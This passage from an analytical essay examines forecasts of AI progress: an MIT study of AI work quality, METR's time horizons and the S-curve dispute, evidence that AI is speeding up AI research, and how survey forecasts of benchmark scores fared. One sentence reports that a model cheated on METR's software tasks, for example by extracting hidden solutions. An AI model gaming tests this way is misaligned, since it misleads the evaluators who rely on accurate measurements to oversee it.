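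For 90-minute tasks, the curves fitted to all 41 models give success rates of 62% for minimally sufficient quality, 52% for average quality and 28% for superior quality. If the log-odds of success grew by 0.411 a year at every level, AI would reach any given success rate about one year later for average quality than for minimally sufficient quality, and about three and a half years later for superior quality. Mertens and colleagues' forecasts for 2030 are closer together than that would imply, so their fitted growth must be faster at the higher levels. They still don't expect near-perfect success at average-worker quality until about 2035.

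Small changes in the quality standard have an even larger effect on how long a task models can complete. In the April version, frontier models from spring 2024 succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of about three hours when the standard was minimally sufficient quality. When the standard was average quality, the task length at the same success rate fell to nine minutes.

At superior quality (a score of 9), the success rate was below 50% for tasks of every length. Bove (2026), in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, took this to mean that AI is more likely to fail than succeed when a job requires multiple steps, creativity or precision. That doesn't follow, because the score measures the quality of the answer, not the complexity of the task. A person whose work was always average would never get a 9 either.

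The workers rated only AI answers, so the study has no human baseline. An 8 means the answer matches what the rater expects from an average worker. Real workers' answers to the same scenarios might also score below 8 fairly often. If so, AI could match them well before its own success rate approached 100%.

### Why the trend is gentler than on agent benchmarks

The obvious explanation for the slower trend is that the data end in August 2025, before most of the jumps described above. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view*, which announced the study in April, contrasted the results with AI's failure on more than 95% of freelance projects, a figure that is now out of date.

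But the dates can't explain the whole gap. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, over almost the same 15 months as the MIT trend, the win-or-tie rate on GDPval rose by 1.39 in log-odds, compared with 0.51 in the MIT study. The tasks or the grading must also contribute.

The models had much less to do in MIT's evaluations than on GDPval. One four-hour MIT scenario calls for a presentation of 10 to 12 slides, but the models could only describe it in text. On GDPval, they had to produce the file. Developers have greatly improved how models use software, check files and work through many steps, but a single text answer shows little of that progress.

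The short answers may also help explain why task length mattered so little. If a few hundred words can pass as a week's work, the AI may not have to get many more steps right than on a five-minute task. Mertens and colleagues argue instead that the 700-word limit should have hurt AI more on long tasks, which would make its success rate fall faster as tasks get longer.

The mix of tasks also flattens the trend, just as a benchmark with a wide range of difficulty has a gentler slope in Epoch's index. Task selection matters too. Mercor kept the accounting tasks that leading models did worst on, whereas the MIT researchers kept tasks that GPT-4 labeled as ones AI would help with and GPT-5 classified as possible in text, so even older models did fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

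Noisy ratings could be just as important. Nearly every answer has only one rating, so nobody can calculate how often two workers would agree. Suppose each rater wrongly passed or failed 18% of answers, the error rate that would explain the disagreements between GDPval's graders. A true success rate of 66% would then appear as 60%, and 83% as 71%. The true rate would be rising almost twice as fast in log-odds as the measured rate. The measured rate could also never exceed 82%, however good AI became, so it could not reach the forecast of 88% to 97%.

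The paper's appendix contains some evidence that less attentive raters seem to make progress look slower. The researchers had already discarded 43% of their data, including everything from workers who failed more than one of four attention checks. Among the remaining workers, ratings across all models rose by 0.414 a year in log-odds for those who passed every check and by 0.336 for those who failed one, a difference of about three standard errors. However, the link between task length and success was almost identical in both groups, so inattention probably doesn't explain why that link is weak.

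### Objections and limits

Among other objections, *Rising Tides*, a blog post on the April version, argues that "minimally sufficient" is too low a standard for a legal brief or an engineering calculation, because someone would have to check every answer and lose the time AI had saved. This is a strong objection to using the 60% or 70% figure as a measure of automation. It matters less for the trend, since the researchers also report the stricter levels.

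The post also suggests that raters may have been tired or generous when they judged long tasks, which would weaken the link with length. The identical results for more and less attentive workers are slight evidence against tiredness, but they don't rule out generosity. Workers can easily check the total on a restaurant bill, but they can't tell whether a plausible plan for a nine-month programme would work just by reading it.

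Another objection is that Prolific's users often rate AI output and probably guessed that they were reading it, which could have made them harsher or more lenient. The post also casts doubt on the workers' estimates of how long the tasks take. Errors in those estimates would make the link look weaker than it is, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to hide a link as steep as METR's.

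Finally, the post criticises the study for telling GPT-4, which selected the tasks, to consider technology expected within 12 to 24 months. This affected which tasks were included but not how workers rated the answers. If anything, it would have let in some tasks too hard for the models of the time.

Mertens and colleagues describe their forecast as an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to keep scaling up and algorithms may improve more slowly. But progress can also speed up. By December 2025, four months after the newest models in the study, the top GDPval score was more than 20 points above its earlier trend. The researchers also acknowledge that the forecast depends on the shape of the curve near 100%, where they have almost no data, although another S-shaped curve gave similar results.

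Their other warnings concern what the success rates mean for jobs. The study leaves out physical work, conversations with clients and anything that requires opening files, and it gives the AI information that a firm might find hard to collect. Matthias Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that the rates don't mean the same share of tasks "can or should be automated today". Neil Thompson, the group's director, argues in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (2026) that price matters as well as ability, because firms will give work to AI when it is cheaper than a person. The study didn't measure what any of its answers cost.

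## METR's time horizons and the dispute over when growth will slow

In the MIT study, the length of a task made little difference to whether AI succeeded. On METR's software and research tasks, success falls about four times as steeply as tasks get longer, so the length of task a model can complete is a better measure of its ability there. Lee calls METR's chart of those lengths the most famous in AI, and it is central to a dispute about whether AI progress will soon slow.

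### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes a person, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. An AI model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon on the same curve is shorter, at h × e^(−1.39/β).

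METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about seven minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about seven seconds. The 99% figure extrapolates too far to take literally, but the horizon clearly shrinks very fast as the required reliability rises. The 80% horizon was also no better than that of some older models, so a forecaster who tracked it would have missed the record 50% horizon.

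The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The table gives its estimates, with Lee's figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% range |
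|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

By May, the longest horizon on the chart was 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

The growth rate depends heavily on where the trend starts. The last column below projects each rate forward one year from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours.

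| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. Switching to the new set raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. Largely as a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

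Equal multiples of task length may not be equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 started near the bottom of the flat stretch, so part of the fast growth since 2023 required little gain in ability. The flat stretch can't explain all of the growth, because the horizon also doubled about every 97 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which were both already past it.

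### Why a horizon isn't human-level accuracy

A 12-hour horizon means that the model probably fails half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours, and a law firm would not keep an associate who failed that often. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, made this objection when the Mythos result caused alarm. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he added that a software engineer's real job may involve overseeing projects that last months or years.

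The tasks also differ from professional work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: software can score every task automatically, no task involves working with or competing against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that AI's abilities vary greatly from one type of task to another.

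Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. If they were all slow by the same factor, the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time wouldn't change. So his objection weakens claims that AI matches people more than it weakens the trend. Automatic scoring could distort the trend, though, because developers can train models on work that software can check.

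OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided, gives an idea of how much difference this makes. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting the middle of each range into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is a doubling time of five months. METR had already estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours in February.

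Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right about the overestimate. It is less certain that ability in real research is growing more slowly than the chart suggests, because researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, and the two ranges in my estimate are very broad.

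### An S-curve fitted in February 2026

The best-known case for a slowdown is a paper dated 4 February 2026. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models from METR's original data:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling, and slows after that. The best fit put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared, whereas METR had placed it far in the future.

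Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised the squared error in minutes, which gives the longest horizons most of the influence. Missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by 10 counts four times as much as missing GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by 5, though the first error is 7% and the second is over 90%. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so equal percentage errors count equally. The S-curve had a squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues note that the two aren't directly comparable because each curve was fitted to minimise a different error.

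Their stated aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". They did not present the curve as a forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible.

The curve failed almost immediately. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 for Grok 4 in July, so a midpoint in early June implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, the day after the date on the paper, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours. The new task set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to only about five hours. The 15 models also excluded Opus 4.5, which METR had already estimated at 289 minutes on the original tasks, above the implied ceiling.

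Ge and colleagues' second model has held up better. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic model and one for the reasoning that developers later trained into it. The basic curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to do so in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then falls below it unless there is another breakthrough. Opus 4.6's result therefore refutes the simple S-curve but hardly tests the second model.

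### Why early data can't locate the ceiling

Suppose an invented horizon starts at 10 minutes and at first doubles every three months. After q quarters, an S-curve with a ceiling of γ minutes gives:

h = γ/(1 + (γ/10 − 1) × 2^(−q))

The table compares two ceilings, one ten times the other, with growth that never slows. All horizons are in minutes.

| Time | Ceiling of 500 | Ceiling of 5,000 | No ceiling |
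|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 months | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 months | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| 9 months | 70 | 79 | 80 |
| 12 months | 123 | 155 | 160 |
| 24 months | 420 | 1,695 | 2,560 |

After a year, the horizon without a ceiling is 30% longer than the one with a ceiling of 500 minutes. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 runs from about half its estimate to 2.3 times it, so measurements that noisy would fit all three columns. If the forecaster could also adjust the starting value and the early growth rate, the curves would be even harder to tell apart in the first year. After two years, the horizons are 7, 28 and 43 hours.

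A ceiling becomes visible only once growth slows, and Ge and colleagues had just three models after their supposed inflection point. The last, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had an estimated time horizon of 173 minutes, with a range from 81 to 411. These data fit both a three-hour ceiling and no ceiling, so they are a weak basis for either forecast, which supports Ge and colleagues' general point.

### Guessing how long a trend will last

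On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranked the February paper first among mistaken forecasts of a slowdown in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another name for an S-curve). His other examples are official projections that repeatedly showed solar power levelling off and falling birth rates stabilising. He accepts that all exponential growth eventually ends, but rejects the assumption that it will end around the time someone is analysing it.

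The best way to predict the end, in his view, is to understand the cause, as an engineer might work out the top speed of a type of jet engine. When the cause is unknown, he recommends Lindy's Law, which assumes that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that someone who looks at a trend at a random moment is equally likely to be in the first or second half of its life. If it has lasted a years, the chance that it changes within the next s years is:

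s/(a + s)

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019 and expects it to last another seven years "on average". With this formula, seven years is the median, and the average is infinite. The chance of a change is 1/8 within one year and 2/9 within two, which matches his figure of 22%.

METR's trend was a year old at the start of 2020, so the rule gives a 50% chance of a change during that year, then 33%, 25%, 20% and 17% for the next four years. These add up to about 1.5 expected changes in five years, and there was one, when reasoning models arrived in 2024. This fits the rule, though five years of one series is a very small test. The rule does badly on Alexander's own example of aircraft. Speeds had risen for decades before the record stuck at about 3,500 km/h, so the rule would have predicted decades more growth.

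The change in 2024 was also an acceleration. The rule gives the chance that a trend changes but not the direction, so it can't support a forecast of steady growth over one of faster growth. The result also depends on when the current trend began. If it began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it is now a little over two years old, and the chance of a change within a year is about 31%, not 12.5%. Either chance is high enough to matter in a one-year forecast.

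### What is driving the growth

The causes are partly known. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Several changes came within months of each other, including more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, so researchers can't separate their effects using the data. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused their training on.

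In November 2026, after 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it considered that figure very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

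For a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and a top score of 30%, a doubling would raise the one-year forecast from 57% to 80%. METR's full range gives forecasts from 65% to 93%.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, a company co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also warned that its index favours work that is easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

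Public models offer weaker evidence of acceleration. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that they could also fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the growth rate, and that it is the internal models that rule this out. On Epoch's index, the rise from Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November works out to 26 points a year, nearly double the earlier rate, but that figure rests on two models.

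OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It tracks the average prediction error, or loss, on text and code that the model hasn't seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in 2022–2025.

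Before then, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, according to TheZvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Over the same period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew from about four minutes to about six hours. Nearly all of that growth must have come from later training and reasoning, much as Ge and colleagues' second model assumes. But that model also requires a new breakthrough for growth to continue, and the renewed progress in pretraining may be one.

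The loss figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces, which can alter the loss, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI attributes the faster progress mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Progress driven by investment depends on further spending, but automation could let each advance speed up the next.

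Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to computing power and organisational investment. Yet in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use different indices, so their disagreement may be partly about measurement, but Anthropic's rate still may not apply to the whole industry.

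METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment, tests the proposed cause more directly. It randomly assigned participants to use either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models help more with this kind of work, but the experiment covered only one clearly defined task. A company's progress also depends on experiments that take a fixed amount of computing time no matter how quickly people work.

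### Running out of long tasks

METR's chart is becoming less useful for settling the dispute because the best models now complete most of METR's tasks. To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. The longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people about 30 hours, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

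Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of about 16 hours each, and its curve is as steep as Opus 4.5's. Its 50% horizon is 32 hours if it completes six of them and 68 hours if it completes seven. One extra success more than doubles the estimate, and both estimates are longer than any task in the test. Joel Becker of METR described the same problem with Opus 4.6 in an interview with Lee, saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

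Marcus points out that the test can still measure improvement at 80% or 95% success. Those horizons are more relevant to an employer, but switching to them doesn't help anyone who has already made a forecast about the 50% horizon.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays them at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her colleagues might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure horizons through the end of 2026. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still be failing half of 24-hour tasks by then, because some had already completed well-specified projects that would take a person weeks.

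In an update published on 20 November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This counts against a general slowdown in the second half of the year, though METR's figures for how long humans take on the longest tasks are estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

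Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer horizon on software tasks would not have revealed either weakness, and much professional work depends on such judgement.

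## How year-ahead forecasts of benchmark scores have turned out

Most of the projections so far are made with hindsight, so anyone making them can choose a starting point that suits the known result. Forecasts registered beforehand are a fairer test. For professional work, there are few besides the betting market on the Remote Labor Index, where traders expected too low a score, and Brendan Foody's forecast for APEX-Agents, which is hard to judge because the test has a new version. More of these forecasts exist for programming, mathematics, hacking and computer use.

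### Five benchmarks in 2025

In a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, people forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports 421 respondents, who could skip any question. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath, Cybench, OSWorld and RE-Bench. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. Its starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, so an excellent solution can score above 1.

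Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | +7 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −13 points |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | −1 point |

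The median forecast did well for a year in which scores rose so fast. On the four tests scored in percent, it was off by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change from the starting scores would have been off by 40.

Some of the outcomes are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of them rely on live web pages, so the starting score and the outcome come from noticeably different tests. On FrontierMath, late respondents saw a score of 24% that OpenAI had measured for its o3 model. The outcome comes from Epoch's testing, in which o3 scored at most about 19%.

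### An old baseline and a surprise announcement

Epoch read a few dozen respondents' written explanations and found two likely reasons for the large forecasting error on Cybench. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies not to disclose high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

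AI Digest also gave respondents an outdated starting point, telling them that the best score was 35% when a US government institute had, unknown to AI Digest, already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast implied a gain of 1.11 in log-odds. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 71%, so the outdated starting point could explain almost half of the 20-point miss.

OpenAI announced o3 before 2025 began, while the survey was still open, and its 24% on FrontierMath was already higher than the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median after it was about 10 points too high. AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, ranked 138 people who had answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The combined median of 40% was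 almost exactly right because it mixed a group whose forecasts were far too low with a larger group whose forecasts were somewhat too high.

More information didn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. In May 2025, Epoch's own analyst expected the FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by December and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. He later concluded that he had read too much into o3's sudden jump.

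SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was clearly too high. Respondents argued that companies were training their models for this kind of task and that scores usually climb quickly in the middle of the S-curve. Epoch considers these arguments sound and is puzzled that they failed. At the time, the many models Epoch had run had together solved 87% of the tasks, so reaching the forecast score of 88% required one model to do about as well as all of them combined. The score in December was 7 points below the forecast, but Claude Mythos Preview exceeded 88% in April 2026, only about three months late.

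### A statistical forecast of the same tests

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made forecasts for three of these benchmarks in February 2025. Their method has two steps. The first fits a straight line to the ratings of the best models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The second fits an S-curve from those ratings to the benchmark:

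rating = c × release date + d, then score = σ(e × rating + f)

Pimpale and colleagues first tested six methods on past data from 38 models. Using the ratings to forecast scores gave a typical error of 9.5 points for frontier models, compared with 12.5 for an S-curve fitted directly to release dates, which is the same as the log-odds line in the earlier sections. Some of these tests covered only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence of accuracy over a whole year.

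The forecasts were for January 2026, close enough to the survey's deadline to compare:

| Benchmark | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The model and the people made nearly the same errors on the first two tests, but the people forecast RE-Bench far better. The model's data came almost entirely from systems that predate reasoning models, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that this could make its forecasts too low. Their RE-Bench data also came from lightly tuned agents, while the forecasts were compared with the best score anyone reported.

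Tuning also has a large effect on SWE-bench Verified scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. They therefore made a second forecast, 54%, for simple scaffolds. Only a run in the same set-up could test it. The 87% in the table is the forecast for the best available scaffold.

They also forecast that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 90% around March 2026, and Mythos Preview passed that mark in early April. The forecast was nearly exact, but only because of that one model release. In February, when the record was still on its plateau, the forecast curve would have seemed much too steep.

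A plain line can join the comparison from the spring of 2025. AI Digest reported that the best SWE-bench Verified score had risen from 62% in December to 70% by April, and that OSWorld was about halfway to the median forecast, which means roughly 42%. Extending those four months to the end of the year gives these results:

| Benchmark | Survey median | Straight line in percent | Straight line in log-odds | Outcome |
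|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 86% | 83% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 78% | 79% | 72.6% |

The trend lines were more accurate than the human forecasters on both tests. But the lines used four more months of data and had to predict only eight months ahead, so this doesn't show that a trend line beats a crowd of forecasters given the same information.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

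Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey. In a January 2026 post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she scored her own answers, which she had registered a week before the o3 announcement. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 was much too low, at about $17 billion compared with an actual figure of about $30.5 billion.

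She suspects that the survey's starting figure of about $4.5 billion was too low and that the true figure was closer to $6.4 billion. With that starting figure, the growth rate she assumed would have given about $24 billion, still well short. The survey's median respondent also guessed too low, forecasting $16 billion. Both results go against the common view that forecasters overrate how useful AI will be, although revenue is a poor measure of how much of anyone's job AI can do.

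Cotra forecast a top score of 169 on Epoch's capabilities index by the end of 2026. The record at the time was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast almost exactly continued the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 173.4 in November, three or four months ahead of that trend.

She forecast that METR's 50% time horizon would rise from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a little because growth might have sped up. A month later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least once, though only four of them reliably. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end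 of the year.

METR's original tasks can't show which figure is closer, because estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate for that model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the runs in which it had cheated, for example by extracting hidden solutions. Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks in November, but these change the test she was forecasting, as she had expected they would.

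Still, 24 hours was almost certainly too low. If the horizon was 16 hours when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it would reach about 41 hours by the end of December even on METR's slowest trend, in which the horizon doubles every 196 days.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked similar questions of specialists and of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In its 2022 tournament, 169 people made forecasts about AI and other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what later happened:

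| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The table is better evidence of one large mistake than of four, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong about all four events. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but that calculation wrongly treats the events as independent.

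Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. This comparison favors the simple rules because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts for the 2025 benchmarks. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

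The Forecasting Research Institute's current expert panel has also been too cautious. In late 2025, the panel's median forecast for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The paper that introduced the test, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, reports that the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the median forecast.

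A reader commented on the post that the hard set had only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one, the median forecast amounted to two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was clearly too low, but missing by three problems is much less dramatic than the five-year miss. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of 12 points.

The panel's next forecast began to look too low even sooner. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast what METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR put Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open. METR finds that the 80% horizon grows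 at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, and its slowest trend would have raised the record from 1.5 hours to 3.7 by December, which is higher than all three medians.

### Whether the ranges were wide enough

Respondents to the AI 2025 survey could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Fewer than four in ten benchmark forecasts included a usable range.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
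|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| AI company revenue | 57.7% |

The average across the five benchmarks is 81%, almost exactly what it should be. The OSWorld figure may be slightly off, because Epoch seems to have calculated it before raising the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%. The revenue ranges were much too narrow.

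The benchmark average is less reassuring than it looks because it is based on hundreds of ranges but only five results. If every forecaster had given the same range for a benchmark, that benchmark's share would have been either zero or 100%. Forecasters can use the errors themselves to judge how wide a range should be. The median forecast's four errors measured in percentage points have a root mean square of 12 points. If future errors are similar and roughly normal, an 80% range needs to extend about 16 points either side of the forecast, or closer to 19 after allowing for the small sample.

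Cotra gave a 60% chance that the METR horizon would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. The true figure may well be higher, but a 60% range should miss two times in five. Pimpale and colleagues' ranges allowed for large surprises. Their 95% range for when an AI would match the expert level on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033. AI reached that level early, by the end of 2025. This was inside the range, though the range left far more room for delay than for early arrival. A range of nearly eight years is also little help to anyone planning for next year.

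### How few results there are

The five benchmarks are not independent tests of forecasting, because one model, Claude Opus 4.5, set the final scores on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, where it solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic ran. If Anthropic had released it six weeks later, both scores could have been lower. On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the survey median was 6.6 points too low on average, with a standard error of 6 points even if the errors were independent. That is too little evidence to say that the respondents were biased towards predicting slow progress.

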